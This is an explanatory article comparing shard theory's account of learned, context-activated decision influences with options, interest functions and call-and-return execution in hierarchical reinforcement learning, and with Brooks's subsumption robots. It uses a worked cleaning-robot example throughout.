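# Shards compared with options, skills and behavior modules in reinforcement learning and robotics

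## What a shard is, and the designs it resembles

Shard theory is an account of how an agent that learns from reward acquires its values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in the September 2022 essay *The shard theory of human values*, and the research program around the essay covers artificial neural networks as well as people. The theory holds that learning produces many separate influences on an agent's decisions, rather than one overall goal, and that each influence is active only in some circumstances. Pope and Turner call these influences shards.

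By then, engineers had been building agents out of parts that look similar for decades. Researchers in reinforcement learning have options and skills, and roboticists have behavior modules and several schemes for deciding which module controls the robot. These designs have definitions, working code and a long record of successes and failures, while the definition of a shard is still informal. If a shard is one of these parts under a new name, that record applies directly to shard theory. If it is something else, it should be possible to say how it differs.

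### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal. At each step, the agent is in some state *s* (for a robot, perhaps its position and remaining battery charge) and takes an action *a*. The environment then returns a new state and a reward *r*, which is a single number. The usual formal model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

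A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A good policy is one that brings in a large return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly a reward's value shrinks with delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 100 counts as 100 if the next action earns it, 90 if it comes one step later, and 81 if it comes two steps later. In many problems, the agent's run, called an episode, ends when it reaches certain states, and it receives no reward after that.

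The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy these values satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where E stands for the expected value, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. An agent that knew these numbers could act perfectly just by picking the action with the highest Q in whatever state it was in. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, estimates them from experience: after each step it shifts the old estimate for the action taken a little way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, so that actions which preceded a high return become more probable.

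In current systems, a neural network usually holds the policy, the value estimates or both, and learning changes the network's weights. Shard theory starts from this fact. Reward strengthens or weakens computations in the network that contributed to recent behavior. This process does not guarantee that the network will represent the reward, let alone pursue it.

### From a reflex to a shard

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby learning to reach for a pouch of juice. When the baby gets some juice into its mouth, simple built-in circuitry in its brain responds to the taste of sugar, and a process called credit assignment strengthens some of the computations that were running shortly before. One of these might amount to "if juice is seen, reach". The next time the baby sees a pouch, it is more likely to reach for it.

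So far this is a reflex. But the baby's brain is also learning to predict what it will see and hear, and in doing so it develops a world model, in which juice is a kind of object that still exists when it is out of sight. Computations that use the world model can also lead to juice, and when they do, the sugar strengthens them too. Over time the baby develops a set of juice-related influences. Some still respond to a pouch the baby can see, while others favor any plan that the world model predicts will end with juice.

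A shard is a set of learned, contextually activated computations that influence decisions and that grew out of similar past reinforcement events. A subshard is one component of a shard, such as "if a juice pouch is in front of me, grab it" in a juice shard. The definition groups computations by their history. Grabbing a pouch and planning a route to one belong to the same shard because juice reinforced both, even if they don't resemble each other or sit near each other in the network. Engineers normally define modules by function or wiring, so shards and modules may divide the same system differently.

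A shard's context is the set of inputs that reach its circuit inside the network, rather than the outside situation. If a baby sits a foot away from a juice pouch without noticing it, the context for the juice shard is absent. If something makes the baby think of juice, the context can be present even with no juice in the room.

Several shards may be active at once, but the baby can only do one thing at a time. Pope and Turner describe the shards as bidding. A bid is a push for or against a plan or an action, shaped by reinforcement. When the juice shard is active, it bids for plans that lead to juice by firing in ways that made the baby more likely to carry out such plans in the past. It may also bid against plans that don't involve juice. Pope and Turner give no rule for how much each bid weighs or how bids combine.

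The account is meant to apply well beyond infancy. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the research center where Turner was a postdoc, summarizes the essay with an adult example. A person sees a friend smile, and the person's reward center activates. Credit assignment then strengthens and generalizes the thoughts that led to this, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke, which creates a lasting influence in similar contexts.

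### How large a shard can get

David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview published the month before Pope and Turner's essay, is more explicit about where shards are supposed to be. Udell takes them to be subcircuits of deep neural networks. The smallest ones just detect a particular input and produce a fixed sequence of movements. In Udell's example, a baby likes lollipops, and its first relevant circuit responds to a bright red disk in the middle of its visual field by reaching.

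Udell also suggests how such a circuit could grow. Suppose the brain's built-in rule for credit assignment is crude, and strengthens every computation that started in the last thirty seconds. The rule will reinforce random twitches along with useful reaching. But twitches do not reliably lead to sugar, so they gain little over the long run and survive, if at all, as rote tics, while reaching continues to lead to sugar. If the baby's crying happens to bring a lollipop close enough to trigger the reaching circuit, the sugar that follows strengthens the crying as well. Crying and reaching then form a chain that responds to a wider range of inputs than reaching did alone. For Udell, a typical shard is an aggregate of many subshards linked in this way.

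The most sophisticated shards have rich world models of their own, and Udell thinks it is useful to model them as players in a negotiation. For example, a student might turn down the best law school on offer for fear that it would feed an egoistic streak. Udell's explanation is that the school would repeatedly reinforce the student's egoistic shard, so the other shards steer away from it while they still can. Another example is a drinker who alternates between binges and careful avoidance of bars. Here a coalition of shards keeps the drinking shard inactive by avoiding anything to do with alcohol, until some cue gets through. These examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, and other theories of motivation could explain both people without much trouble. The term "shard" thus covers both a circuit no cleverer than a thermostat and something that can anticipate its own future reinforcement,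 so an engineered design might match one well and the other poorly.

Even so, Pope and Turner say that shards are not full subagents, meaning complete agents with their own beliefs, goals and planning. A reader of the essay asked whether this meant only that shards share parts of a world model, or that even a complicated shard with a long planning horizon would fall short of agency. One of the two authors guessed that even the most advanced shards probably have no private world models that they can use in relative isolation from the rest. The author added that the caveat was meant to stop readers from imagining a crowd of homunculi, and that there was too little evidence to say much about advanced shards.

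Udell allows more possibilities. Shards in one large network may share all their feature detectors, the circuits that recognize things like juice or red disks, in which case every shard uses the same world model. A shard might also have its own detectors and therefore its own way of categorizing the world, which would guide behavior only while that shard was active. The definition of a shard is compatible with both, so which one holds in a given network is an empirical question.

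### The engineered designs

A flat reinforcement learning agent has a single policy over primitive actions and makes a new decision at every step, which makes long tasks difficult. Course slides from Stanford University (2026) give the examples of cooking focaccia, driving to Yosemite, and fixing a bug that makes a neural network's training loss explode. Such tasks take the agent through a very large number of states and give it many opportunities to make mistakes. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the work between levels, with more abstract decisions made at higher levels. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, 2026) teaches a version in which managers propose high-level goals and workers take concrete low-level actions.

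Options are the most common way to make this precise. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) wanted the smallest extension of reinforcement learning that would give a general treatment of knowledge and action over longer stretches of time. Their unit, the option, is a course of action with conditions for starting, a policy to follow and conditions for stopping. Lecture slides from McGill University (2025) illustrate it with a robot that goes forward if there is no obstacle ahead and keeps going until it gets too close to something.

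A skill is a reusable learned behavior. It is often a policy that takes a skill label as an extra input, so one network can make an agent walk forward when given one label and turn around when given another. A skill library is a stored collection of skills with a way of choosing among them.

In robotics, Rodney Brooks developed a different form of modular control, the subsumption architecture, at MIT in the 1980s. Its layers of behavior run in parallel without a central planner, and some override the inputs or outputs of others. Each layer links sensing to acting for one purpose, such as avoiding collisions or exploring.

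In robotics and the study of animal behavior, action selection is the problem of deciding what to do next when several behaviors are possible but only one body can carry them out. Arbitration is any procedure that makes this decision when several modules are active at once, such as a fixed order of priority, a vote or a contest of strength. In modular reinforcement learning, each of several learners trains on its own reward, and arbitration has to turn their separate preferences into one action.

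These traditions have never been separate. The McGill slides list behaviors in robotics among the inspirations for options, along with macro-actions (fixed sequences of simple actions) and methods that combine planning with control.

### How the comparison arose

Pope and Turner's essay is dated 4 September 2022 and has 67 comments on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong. The comparison with options arose indirectly in one of those comments.

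One reader thought the essay's passage on bidding resembled an account of how the lamprey, a primitive fish, decides what to do. The account comes from Scott Alexander's review of *The Hungry Brain*, Stephan Guyenet's book on the neuroscience of appetite. It describes brain regions that submit bids for different behaviors, and it calls each such region an "option generator". A second reader replied that the descriptions, and even the terms, were very similar to those in hierarchical reinforcement learning, and cited the 1999 paper by Sutton and colleagues as an example. This reader explained that an option in that paper is a sub-policy that puts primitive actions together in sequence, that higher-level controllers can activate or deactivate it, and that reinforcement can improve it. The reader assumed that Pope or Turner, or both, had this literature or something like it in mind when they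 used the same term.

In context, the remark that began the comparison most naturally reads as comparing the lamprey account with the options framework. It connects to shard theory only through the guess about what Pope and Turner had in mind, so it is not a worked-out argument that shards are options. It also relies on the word "option", which the two accounts use differently. In the lamprey account, a brain region generates options, which are the alternatives available to the animal, whereas an option in Sutton and colleagues' framework is itself the thing that runs. The remark is still a good lead, because learned sub-policies that switch on and off are at least the right sort of thing to compare with a shard, but the detailed comparison remains to be done.

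### A robot in a corridor

A cleaning robot can serve as the example for all the designs. It stands in a corridor cell with a dirt patch on its left and a charger on its right. It has a cleaning module and a charging module and can take three actions.

| Action | What happens | Reward to the cleaning module | Reward to the charging module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | The robot reaches the dirt patch and the episode ends | 10 | 0 |
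| Right | The robot reaches the charger and the episode ends | 0 | 10 |
| Stay | The robot remains in the cell and the episode continues | 0 | 0 |

The discount factor is 0.6, and each action always has the result shown in the table. The robot can take only one action per step, however many modules it has. In designs where each module has its own learner, each learner computes its own Q values for the same three actions from its own column of rewards. In designs without learning, such as Brooks's early robots, the modules are a behavior that heads for dirt and a behavior that heads for the charger.

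The Stanford slides list three choices in designing a hierarchical agent: how to represent skills or goals, when to switch from one to the next, and how to supervise each level. The list is useful, but it suits designs in which a higher level directs a lower one, and shards may have no such higher level. Five questions cover all the designs compared here.

- What activates a part? It could be a condition on the outside state, an order from a higher level or a signal inside the network. Some modules are simply always on.
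- What does the part contain? The corridor robot's charging module might be a fixed turn to the right, a complete policy, a table of Q values or something that consults a world model.
- When does it stop? Some parts keep control until a stopping condition holds. Others have influence only for as long as their inputs last, and have to win it again at every step.
- How does the agent settle conflicts? If the cleaning module favors Left and the charging module favors Right, something has to determine which way the wheels turn, even if no engineer ever designed a component for the purpose.
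- Where does the part come from? An engineer may have written it by hand, or fixed its boundaries and left learning to fill in the rest. A shard is supposed to form in the course of training, with nobody having marked out a place for it.

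## An option's three parts set beside a shard

The option is a good place to start the comparison, because its definition answers most of the five questions directly. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The policy π gives the probability of each action while the option is running.
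- The termination function β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives there.

For an option that opens doors, the initiation set might contain the states in which there is a door. The policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the termination function ends the option once the door is open. Luo's example is a squirrel that stores food. The squirrel can start the option when it has acorns in its cheek pouches, the policy is to carry them and find a drey (a squirrel's nest), and the option ends when the acorns are in the drey. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) still defines an option by these three parts.

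A single action also counts as an option. It can start wherever the action is possible, and it always stops after one step. This lets an agent choose between "turn left" and "go to the charger" in the same way, even though the second may take many steps.

The initiation set and the termination function also limit which states the policy has to cover. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot that docks with its battery charger. An engineer might write a docking policy that works only in states where the charger is in sight. The initiation set then contains only those states, and the option stops when the robot docks or loses sight of the charger.

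An option is Markov if its policy and termination function depend only on the current state. A Markov option can't be set to stop after twenty steps, because the current state doesn't record how long the option has been running. A semi-Markov option can, because it may use everything that has happened since it started.

### What an option is worth

Suppose an option takes three steps and earns a reward of 10 only on the third. With a discount factor of 0.9, the option is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 at its start.

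The 8.1 covers only what the agent earns while the option runs. The full value of an option also includes what the agent can expect afterwards:

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)]

Here *o* is the option, *k* is the number of steps it lasts, s′ is the state in which it stops, and V(s′) is the return the agent can expect from there. Both *k* and s′ may vary from one run to the next, so the formula takes an expected value.

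To plan with an option, an agent needs a model of it, and the model has two parts. The reward model gives the expected discounted reward during the option, which is 8.1 in the example. The transition model has an entry for each state in which the option might stop. The entry for s′ is the sum, over every *k*, of γᵏ times the probability that the option stops there after exactly *k* steps. If the three-step option always stops in the same state, the entry for that state is 0.9³ = 0.729. This number combines how likely the outcome is with how long it takes, so it is not a probability.

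The corridor robot example shows how a planner can use such models. Suppose the dirt patch is still one step to the left, but the charger is now three steps to the right. The robot gets a reward of 10 the first time it reaches each one, and it carries on afterward. The discount factor is 0.9. The robot has a cleaning option, which takes it to the dirt, and a charging option, which takes it to the charger.

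If the robot charges first, it earns 8.1 and the dirt is then four steps away. The cleaning option is worth 7.29 from there, so the plan is worth 8.1 + 0.729 × 7.29, or about 13.4. If the robot cleans first, it earns 10 on the first step, and the charger is then four steps away. That plan is worth 10 + 0.9 × 7.29, or about 16.6. The planner can determine that cleaning first is better by combining two models for each plan, without simulating individual steps.

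Sutton and colleagues tested this kind of planning in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where each action moved the agent in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. They gave the planner eight hallway options, two per room, each leading to one of the room's exits, and an accurate model of each option. The planner used value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's estimated value from the estimates for the states it can lead to. With only single actions, accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per iteration, but with the hallway options, every state had an accurate value after two iterations.

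That goal was in a hallway, so the hallway options could reach it. When the experimenters moved the goal to the middle of a room, planning with these options alone could not completely solve the task, and the planner needed single actions as well. The options still helped, because once accurate values had spread from the goal to the nearest hallway, the options let those values spread from room to room.

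To chain options together, a planner also needs to know where one option leaves the agent, so that it can predict what the next will do. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes several ways to store this information. A model might keep the full distribution over end states, reduce them to a few abstract ones, or keep only the average. Averages are easy to learn but can mislead. If an option stops at the left end of a corridor half the time and at the right end the other half, its average end state is the middle, where it never stops. Such errors can build up as the plan gets longer.

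An agent can learn the value of an option without ever selecting it. If the option is Markov, any action that matches the option's policy provides some evidence about its value. Sutton and colleagues had an agent choose single actions at random, and the agent still learned the values of the hallway options.

### Why options make the process semi-Markov

In a Markov decision process, every decision lasts one step, but when an agent chooses among options, one option may take three steps and another thirty. A semi-Markov decision process allows for this by giving each decision a duration, which can be random.

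Sutton and colleagues prove that a Markov decision process with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process if each option runs until it terminates. The probabilities of every possible reward, end state and duration then depend only on the option and the state in which the agent picked it. Standard methods therefore need only small changes. Q-learning, for example, can update once each time an option finishes, moving the old estimate towards r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′), where *r* is now the discounted total of the rewards during the option.

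At individual steps, however, the agent's choice of action depends on which option is running as well as on the state. An option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down may call for different actions when the hand is in the same position. The agent therefore has to keep the label of the running option in memory. A shard's definition includes no such label, which makes a large difference to how long shards and options each last.

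### Permission and activation

An option's initiation set is the set of states in which the agent can start the option. In those states, the high-level policy still has to choose the option. An option that is available but not chosen has no effect on what the agent does.

An active shard bids, and its bid counts towards the decision even if other shards outweigh it, so a shard is never merely available in this sense. Activation also comes in degrees, so a pouch of juice within reach might activate the juice shard strongly and a passing thought of juice only weakly.

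The triggers also differ. An option's initiation set consists of environment states, whereas a shard's context consists of inputs inside the network. If a baby hasn't noticed a juice pouch within reach, the state is in the initiation set of a pouch-grabbing option, but the juice shard is inactive.

Researchers have changed the initiation set in ways that make it more like a shard. Klissarov and colleagues note that implementations may replace the yes-or-no condition with a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Researchers do this because a neural network learns by small adjustments, which work on a smooth function but not on a set with a sharp boundary.

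*Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020) gives each option an interest function, a learned measure of how strongly the option applies in each state. The agent multiplies the high-level policy's probability for each option by the option's interest, then rescales the products to add up to 1 to get the probability of choosing each option. Suppose the corridor robot's high-level policy gives cleaning a probability of 0.75 and charging 0.25. The battery is low, so interest in cleaning is 0.2 and interest in charging is 0.9. The products are 0.15 and 0.225, and after rescaling the robot cleans with probability 0.4 and charges with probability 0.6. If every interest is 0 or 1, the interest function acts as an ordinary initiation set.

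The experiments suggest that options can learn where they apply. In a four-room grid, Khetarpal and colleagues fixed the high-level policy so that it chose evenly among four options, and trained agents with and without interest functions for 500 episodes. Over 70 runs, the agents with interest functions reached the goal in roughly 100 fewer steps on average, and only their options came to specialize in different parts of the grid. In a simulated 3D room where the agent had to find a red box, one option learned to scan the room and another to move to the box once it was in view.

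They also trained a simulated two-legged runner to move forward, then changed the reward so that it had to move backward. In the agent with interest functions, one option came to specialize in moving forward and the other in moving backward. In the agent without them, both options ended up moving backward. The first result is a bit like what shard theory would predict, because an earlier behavior survived a change in reward by having become a separate part of the agent. But the designers had given the agent two options and an interest function for each, whereas shards are supposed to form without being designed in.

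In *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (Wan and Sutton, 2022), interest has a different meaning: the probability that an option is available at a given decision. At each decision, the agent uses these probabilities to draw a random initiation set and considers only the options in it. If the charging option had an interest of 0.9, the agent would consider it at 90 percent of decisions. This is meant to save computation. In Wan and Sutton's example, an agent that is full doesn't need to consider how to find food. This is close to the idea of a food shard that is inactive after a meal.

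Khetarpal and colleagues illustrated a drawback of saving computation this way. Their agent had 16 options in a maze and could start only those whose interest was above a threshold. A higher threshold left the agent fewer choices and sped up learning at first, but it also limited how good its final behavior could be.

In both versions, activation varies by degree only as the probability that an option is selected. If the charging option has a 60 percent chance of selection, it controls the robot completely on 60 percent of occasions and has no influence on the rest. A moderately active charging shard would have a moderate influence every time. Agents that blend several options into each action come closer to how shards work, but they no longer give one option control at a time.

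Making options respond to internal inputs is easier, because the mathematics doesn't require the state to be an outside observer's description of the world. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) describes states by lists of features, which can be the activities of hidden units in a neural network. An interest function that used such features would respond to what the network had registered, so it could be near zero for the baby who hasn't noticed the pouch. Someone would still have to choose which of the network's many features to use.

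### Commitment and context

Call-and-return is the most common way to run options. The high-level policy picks an option, the option controls every action until it terminates, and then the high-level policy picks again. This saves computation, since the agent chooses among options only when one ends. Klissarov and colleagues identify commitment as a potential drawback, because the agent can't switch if something better comes up halfway through.

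Interruption solves this problem. At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing with the current option, Q(s, o), with V(s), the value of choosing again. If continuing is worth less, it switches. Suppose the corridor robot is two steps from the charger, so the charging reward is worth 9. Someone drops litter in the next cell, where cleaning it up would earn a reward of 10 at once. If only these two rewards count, a call-and-return robot carries on to the charger because its option hasn't finished, while a robot that checks for interruption turns to the litter.

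Sutton and colleagues prove that interrupting options in this way never lowers the agent's expected return, as long as the options and the high-level policy stay fixed. They illustrate this with an agent that travels between landmarks. Each option heads straight for one landmark and stops on arrival. The best route that completes every option takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent can turn toward the next landmark before reaching the current one, and the trip takes 474 steps. The best possible route using single actions takes 425.

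Interruption helped even more in a task where the agent had to move a weight from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brought the weight to rest at 1 and another brought it to rest at 2, but the second could start only once the weight was past 0.5. Without interruption, the weight had to slow almost to a stop at 1 and then speed up again, so the task took more than 200 steps, compared with 121 when the agent could interrupt the first option.

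An agent doesn't have to make this check at every step. Klissarov and colleagues describe a setting, *k*, for the number of steps between checks. Setting *k* to the length of the option gives call-and-return, while setting it to 1 makes the agent reconsider at every step. Even if the agent then never follows an option for more than one step, options can still be useful, because planning with them may be a faster way to find the values it bases its choices on.

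The three parts of an option therefore don't determine how long it stays in control. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "execution mechanism" for the procedure that organizes and calls the policies at each level. It argues that researchers have largely overlooked the choice of mechanism in both training and deployment.

In some agents, a learned stopping rule makes no measurable difference. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) compared agents that had learned when to stop their options with matched agents that had to choose again at every step. The two groups were indistinguishable when frozen and evaluated exactly. An agent that chooses again at every step is closer to shard theory than a call-and-return agent is, because its options have to win control again each time.

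A shard has no termination function. Its influence lasts as long as the inputs that activate it, so if an agent keeps doing the same thing for a long time, the relevant context must have stayed the same. Often the behavior itself ensures this. A baby that reaches for a pouch brings the pouch closer, which activates the juice shard at least as strongly as before. A robot that heads for a visible charger usually keeps it in view. To an observer, this persistence could look exactly like a commitment to finish.

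Sunk costs offer a way to test the difference. People often continue with a project because of what they have already put into it, even when they would do better to stop. Pope and Turner want to explain human biases as well as values, and in their terms they have to explain this bias partly by context. Suppose someone is halfway through renovating a kitchen and it is going badly. The shards that favored the renovation at the start still receive many of the same inputs, such as the plans on the table and questions from friends, so they keep bidding for it. The thought of the money already spent might also activate a shard that opposes waste.

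Call-and-return would explain the same behavior differently. The renovation option has started and hasn't met its stopping condition, so it continues regardless of what the alternatives are now worth. An agent that checked for interruption would avoid this problem because it would compare Q(s, o) with V(s). Both include only future rewards, so past spending doesn't affect the comparison.

These explanations make different predictions. If context keeps the project going, a week away with no reminders should make it easier to give up, even though the person has spent just as much money. If a running option keeps it going, the week away should make little difference unless it meets the option's stopping condition. The explanations also differ on how the amount spent matters. A Markov option responds only to the current state, so it would treat bills of $500 and $20,000 alike unless the state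 included a record of the bill. A semi-Markov option could respond to everything the person had spent since starting. A shard could respond to the amount only through something currently in the person's mind, such as a memory of the invoice.

Memory makes the test harder to apply, though. The thought "I am in the middle of renovating the kitchen" can serve as an internal input that keeps a shard active. A shard sustained this way could behave just like a running option, and shard theory could account for any amount of persistence after the fact. The prediction is more definite for an artificial network with no memory of earlier steps, because it must give the same action probabilities whenever it receives the same input, regardless of what happened before. For a network with memory, an experimenter could change the memory directly while keeping the outside situation the same, and see whether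 the behavior stops.

### Actions and plans

An option's policy takes in a state and outputs an action, and the simplest subshards fit this description well. One example is the subshard "if a juice pouch is in front of me, grab it." Its initiation set consists of the states with a pouch in reach, its policy moves the hand, and it terminates when the hand is holding the pouch. The subshard lacks only an explicit rule for stopping.

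But the juice shard also includes the computations that use the world model to bid on plans instead of outputting movements. An ordinary option has no such computations. Its policy may choose other options as well as actions, as Klissarov and colleagues note, so a "get juice" option could call one option for walking to the kitchen and another for opening the fridge. It would still follow a learned rule about what to do in each state, without comparing predicted outcomes.

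Subgoals make options somewhat more like shards. To give an option a subgoal, Sutton and colleagues assign a value to each state in which it can stop, then train its policy to maximize ordinary rewards plus the value of the state where it stops. For a hallway option, the target hallway might have a value of 1 and every other way out of the room a value of 0. The option then has an aim in the sense that training has shaped it to reach a particular outcome.

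An option's usefulness depends heavily on the choice of subgoal. In their 2022 paper, Sutton and colleagues used a grid with two rooms and a hallway between them. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each step in a region between the start and the hallway gave a reward of −1. An option trained to take the shortest path to the hallway went straight through this region. A reward-respecting option also aimed for the hallway but took the rewards along the way into account, so it went around. They gave a planner accurate models of each option in turn. Compared with using single actions alone, the planner found good values much faster with the reward-respecting option and more slowly with the shortest-path option.

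A reward-respecting option stops in states with high estimated value, where the estimate gives one feature more weight than usual. Suppose having juice normally adds 0.2 to a state's value, but has sometimes added as much as 1. The option trains as if juice were worth 1, so it gets a bonus of 0.8 for stopping with juice. It can therefore learn how to get juice before juice becomes especially valuable. This looks much like a juice shard's behavior, and it also takes account of any reward lost along the way.

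With subgoals and option models, an agent has an aim, a prediction of the outcome and a planner. Shard theory needs the same ingredients but connects them differently. With options, the subgoal shapes the policy during training, but the policy need not represent the subgoal afterwards. The model predicts what the option will do. The planner, not the option, uses the model, and it evaluates everything, including the options, according to the main task. In shard theory, the shards themselves are supposed to evaluate plans.

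The corridor robot's planner ranked "clean, then charge," worth about 16.6, above "charge, then clean," worth 13.4. The cleaning and charging options were steps in both plans, and neither option favored one plan over the other. Suppose a charging shard scores plans by their discounted charging reward. It gives 8.1 to charging first and about 6.6 to cleaning first, so it favors charging first. A cleaning shard that scores plans by their discounted cleaning reward gives 10 to cleaning first and about 5.3 to charging first, so it favors cleaning first.

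Adding these scores reproduces the planner's totals, but only because the example sets each bid equal to a discounted reward. Shard theory doesn't say that bids have this form or that the agent adds them. Still, the example shows that an advanced shard is less like an option than like a value function for one kind of outcome, applied to the predicted results of plans. The subgoal values are similar, but these designs use them to train options, not to choose among plans.

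A shard can also bid against a plan, whereas an option cannot oppose another option. The high-level policy can pass over an option, and an agent might have an option for running away from something, but that option competes for control like any other behavior. When Udell's drinker avoids bars, several shards are supposed to bid against any plan that involves alcohol, and they could do so without supporting the same alternative.

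Options and shards also differ in what makes two of them the same. Two options with identical initiation sets, policies and termination functions are the same option, even if an engineer wrote one and an agent learned the other. A shard, however, is defined by its reinforcement history, so two circuits that behave identically could belong to different shards if different kinds of reward reinforced them.

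| Feature | Option | Shard | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to particular circumstances | Can start only in some states | Active only in some contexts | Yes |
| Simple triggered behavior | Policy that maps states to actions | Subshards such as grabbing a pouch | Yes |
| Can come from reward | Yes, though an engineer may also write it by hand | Yes, by definition | Yes |
| Activation in degrees | Interest function | Strength of activation | After modification, but only as a chance of selection |
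| Response to internal inputs | If the state consists of the network's own features | Yes, by definition | After modification |
| New contest for control at each step | If the agent checks for interruption at every step | Yes | After modification |
| Direction toward an outcome | Subgoal that shapes training, and a model for the planner | World model that predicts where plans lead | After modification, in part |
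| Bids for and against plans | None, since options are steps in plans | Yes | No counterpart in options |
| Shared history of reinforcement | Not part of the definition | Part of the definition | No counterpart in options |
| Stopping rule | Termination function | None, since influence lasts as long as the context | No counterpart in shards |
| Separate chooser | High-level policy | None specified | No counterpart in shards |

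## Subsumption and other ways robots choose among behaviors

An agent with options needs a high-level policy to choose among them. Shard theory describes no such policy, and Rodney Brooks built robots that worked without one. When he started in the mid-1980s, most mobile robots worked in a fixed sequence. Their sensors fed a model of the surroundings, a planner used the model to produce a plan, and another program carried out the plan. Brooks complained in *Intelligence Without Reason* that the best-known of these robots were extremely slow, even in specially prepared rooms where almost nothing moved. Every stage also had to work before the robot could do anything.

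### Layers that override one another

Brooks set out the subsumption architecture, which divides a robot's controller into layers by behavior, in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986). The lowest layer only keeps the robot from touching things. The next makes it wander, and the one above that heads for distant places that look reachable. Brooks planned further layers for building maps, noticing changes and eventually reasoning about objects. Engineers build and debug the lowest layer first, then leave it alone and add the next one on top, so they have a working robot from an early stage.

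Each layer contains several modules. Each module is a finite state machine, a small program that is always in one of a few named states and moves between them when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Sixteen states were more than enough for any module Brooks wrote. The modules share no memory and communicate only by sending messages along wires. If a second message arrives before a module has read the first, the first is lost.

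A higher layer can interfere with a lower one through inhibition or suppression. In inhibition, a wire attached to a module's output blocks outgoing messages for a set time. In suppression, a wire attached to a module's input blocks the usual messages and substitutes its own, which the module processes like any others.

Brooks's first robot, Allen, shows how this works. In its bottom layer, one module treated every obstacle that the sonar detected as a repulsive force, which weakened with the square of the distance, and added up the forces. If the total was large enough, a second module sent a command to move away. A third stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. In the next layer, a module picked a random heading every ten seconds or so. Another module combined this heading with the repulsive force from the bottom layer, and its command suppressed the bottom layer's command to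 move away, while the stopping reflex kept working.

The third layer replaced the random heading with one toward a distant place, while the layers below still steered Allen around obstacles. When people walked in front of the robot, it made a detour and still reached its destination. Over several hours in a laboratory and a machine room it hit nothing, although the people around it took care to move slowly. With only the bottom layer running, it stayed in an open space until something approached, and two people could herd it through a doorway.

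All of these modules ran all the time. The one that picked random headings kept picking them while the third layer suppressed its messages. An outweighed shard also stays active. Its bid still counts toward the decision, though, whereas a suppressed message has no effect on what the robot does.

### The corridor robot with a fixed priority

The corridor robot has dirt on its left and a charger on its right. To control it in Brooks's way, an engineer could write a cleaning layer that sends the command Left whenever there is dirt on the left. A charging layer above it sends the command Right only when the battery is below 20 percent, and this command suppresses the cleaning layer's command. The robot goes left when its battery is at 60 percent and right when it is at 15 percent.

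The order of priority never changes. The robot's behavior depends on battery level only because the charging layer outputs nothing when the battery is charged enough. The robot doesn't weigh cleaning against charging, so it goes to the charger at 19 percent and cleans at 21 percent, regardless of how much dirt there is. If cleaning and charging were shards, a large enough patch of dirt might lead the robot to clean at either level.

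Another problem with the rule is that the charging layer stops sending its command once the battery reaches 20 percent, so the robot leaves and then turns back almost immediately. The engineer could fix this by making the layer keep sending the command until the battery reaches 90 percent, which requires the layer to store the fact that charging has begun. Brooks writes in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that a robot should recharge when its batteries are low and should not switch rapidly between inconsistent behaviors.

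Brooks also worked on a more gradual kind of control, based on research on lobsters, in which sensory input can trigger hormones that strengthen some behaviors and weaken others. He and Paul Viola programmed a robot with a similar system, which reproduced seven of the eight properties of the lobster model. In such a system, the charging behavior could grow steadily stronger as the battery ran down. This is closer to a shard, whose activation comes in degrees, although the designers still decided which signals affected which behaviors.

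### Herbert

Herbert was the most ambitious of these robots. Jonathan Connell programmed it to wander around offices and take empty soda cans from people's desks. It had 24 slow processors, a laser system for finding cans, and 15 behaviors that controlled its arm. Each behavior took input from sensors and sent its output to an arbitration network, which drove the motors. The behaviors did not send messages to each other.

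The behaviors coordinated through their effects on the world. The can finder moved the robot until its arm was in front of a can, but sent no signal to the arm. The arm's behaviors monitored the wheels and started when the wheels stopped turning. The arm then used its own sensors to move the hand until there was a finger on each side of the can. The can interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close, and the arm pulled back once the hand had closed. The hand and arm did the same if a person put a can in Herbert's hand, because no part of the robot depended on how the can had got there.

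In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks used Herbert to argue for the whole approach. He argued that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date and complete, so a robot that senses the right things often enough doesn't need an internal copy. With no stored expectations about what will happen next, the robot can take advantage of lucky accidents and react when circumstances change. The title is a reply to the objection that such robots can't do some sophisticated task. Elephants can't play chess either, but nobody thinks they therefore lack an intelligence worth studying.

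No component of Herbert represented the goal of collecting cans, though someone watching it would naturally say that it wanted them. An observer can infer little from behavior that looks purposeful, because a collection of reflexes might look much the same as an advanced shard that bids on plans, as long as the surroundings triggered the reflexes in the right order.

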